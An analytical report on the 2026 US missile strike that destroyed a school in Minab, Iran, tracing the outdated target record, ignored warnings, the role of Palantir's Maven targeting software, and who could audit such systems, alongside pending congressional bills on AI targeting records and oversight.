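On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

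The best evidence is satellite pictures, which anyone can check. Most of what follows about American procedures comes from officials who spoke anonymously about a Pentagon investigation that began in March. The Pentagon had not published its findings by October, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the Bloomberg investigation appeared. But Reuters had already reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

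#### The target record

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Pictures from 2016 show a fence and a separate school entrance, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and playground markings. But the American database continued to classify the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years and still did not update the main database.

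It is less clear which pictures the targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that their images were around seven years old and did not show the school. But by 2019, seven years before the strike, commercial pictures already showed a playground. The staff's images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or nobody may have recognised what was in them.

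#### The checks

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this plan left too little time to finalise the target list. CNN's sources said the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated Iranian records and that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

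The Pentagon also had teams that worked to foresee harm to civilians, but Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, shrank from ten people to one. None of the teams' members reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

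#### The role of AI

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff to plan attacks. Staff had once spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how each fitted the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The site was entered into Maven with its wrong classification, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

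Officials involved in the investigation said some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

These accounts are compatible. The available reports contain no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself, but people may have checked less because they thought a machine was checking for them. The public still doesn't know how Maven ranked the site, whether it displayed the warnings that CNN's sources described, or what each person who approved the strike saw, all of which an engagement record would show.

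#### Would an audit have caught the error?

The Tomahawks flew to a place that people had approved, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But the database served the same purpose as a target profile. The criterion was roughly "naval facilities of the Revolutionary Guard", and a database entry served as a proxy for it, so in these terms the school was a false match.

A compliance audit might well have passed the strike, since the site was on the target list, commanders approved it, and the missiles hit it. The strike would have failed the audit only if a rule required staff to re-examine outdated records first, and it is unclear from the reports whether such a rule existed. A lawyer who read only the target criterion would also have found nothing wrong, because a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is an ordinary military objective.

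Auditors would have had to compare the entries with the places themselves. A small random sample would probably have missed the school, since a check of 50 out of 1,000 targets would have had a 5% chance of including it. But if 5% of all the entries were wrong (an invented figure), the same sample would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one error, which could have led to a wider search. Checking the oldest records first would have been better still. NDTV reported that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps. This could help with a school that operated openly.

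After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. One person familiar with the tool said it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the school's record was not the only bad one. The tool can compare only the data it receives, so it would not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless somebody had also connected it to the system that held the note.

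So a criteria audit before the war could have found the error quite easily. It might not have saved the school, because an analyst had already noticed the change and, if CNN's sources are right, commanders had also been warned that some of their records were out of date. Audit findings need to lead to action, such as suspending a target until someone has looked at a recent picture of it.

### Who should do the audit

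The chain of command has every record and the staff who understand them. Its investigators appear to have been frank about Minab, since they described a series of missed chances to prevent the strike. But Central Command ordered the investigation into its own attack, and officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months when Bloomberg described it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth told staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision.

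People outside the chain of command may also distrust a finding in its favour. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the Army concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that survivors and families disputed this, and that one survivor complained to Congress. The Army may be right, but outsiders have little evidence for judging its conclusion because the report is unpublished and heavily redacted.

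Inspectors general work inside a department but outside the units they investigate, and they can demand documents. They could sample hundreds of engagement records, which an inquiry into one disaster would not do. The Pentagon's inspector general would need staff who understand trained classifiers. American law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an investigation on national security grounds, though he must explain his reasons to Congress.

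Legislatures can use their control of money to press for information. In June 2026, American senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the Minab investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October. Lawmakers still had not received the report by mid-October. A legislature's pressure depends heavily on which party has the majority, and few members could interpret a match score without expert staff.

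Courts can compel witnesses and punish people, but they hear one case at a time, usually years after the attack. They mostly ask what a commander knew, so the warnings attached to a target would matter more than an error rate over thousands of matches. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so a trial there over Minab is unlikely.

Outside bodies are the most independent checkers but have the least access. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the UN mission's report is not binding, although its evidence could be useful in a later court case. The mission and groups such as Amnesty can study satellite pictures and casualties, which is enough to show that a building was a school, but they cannot see thresholds or read notes in a classified system.

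The chain of command seems a reasonable choice to run a compliance audit, as long as someone else can check its work. It is a poor choice for a criteria audit, because the people who set the criteria would be judging their own decisions. An inspector general with technical staff and a duty to report to the legislature seems better suited to that audit, and could use outside casualty reports to correct the military's own count.

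### Secrecy

Militaries have a good reason to keep engagement records secret. An enemy who learned that the weapon attacks only vehicles with warm engines would let its launchers cool down. Even a list of the weapon's errors could help the enemy. If auditors announced that the weapon reliably ignores logging lorries, the enemy could disguise its launchers as logging lorries, endangering real lorry drivers. If they announced that it attacks crane trucks, drivers could stay away, but the enemy could also park old crane trucks in fields as decoys to use up the weapons.

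The argument for scrutiny is that secrecy also hides mistakes from people who might correct them, as it did with the Patriot missile criteria in 2003.

One option is to let auditors with security clearances see the full records and publish only their conclusions. They might report that a weapon's false matches were acceptably rare in one region but not in another, without revealing its target criteria or what it mistook for a target. The public would have to trust the auditors, and the military could pressure them by threatening to withdraw their clearances. Having the legislature appoint them for a fixed term would help protect them from that pressure.

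Another reply is to delay disclosure until forces have retired that version of the target profile. Its details are then less useful to an enemy, though they still have some use if the next version shares its weaknesses. The release date should be fixed in advance so that officials can't choose one that suits them. The reported plan to hold the Minab report until after an election, for example, has little to do with protecting a target profile.

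Some facts are also kept much more secret than they need to be. An enemy gains very little from learning that a database entry was ten years out of date or that nobody checked it.

### Proposals in Congress

Several American bills would require parts of such a record. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the systems it covers to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also create a repository to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's existing reviews would become law, and its independent testing office would get more work, although the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

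The Senate text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, which is more specific about records. A clause in Kelly's bill requires records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a compliance review after the attack. The clause doesn't mention rejected candidate targets or changes to thresholds, although "decision logic" might cover the thresholds.

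UPI (2026) described another Senate bill, which would require records of how targets are selected and disclosure of which commanders give the orders. Naming the commanders would help investigators find out who knew what.

The repository misses incidents that nobody notices. If nobody finds out that the burning vehicle was a crane truck, the attack is recorded as a success.

The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's version would also extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends targets or helps to plan attacks, including systems like Maven, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported.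 Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

Another provision in the House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report within 30 days of completing it. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid, because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. In October, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

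In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The rule is sensible, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because a commander could have checked the site in the Pentagon's older targeting database, which doesn't depend on AI, and found the same wrong classification. The bill would work better if it also required the source to be recent.

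None of these proposals was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain because the two chambers still had to agree on a text and had little time left. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. He helped write the record-keeping rules and would be well placed to propose them again if they fail this year.
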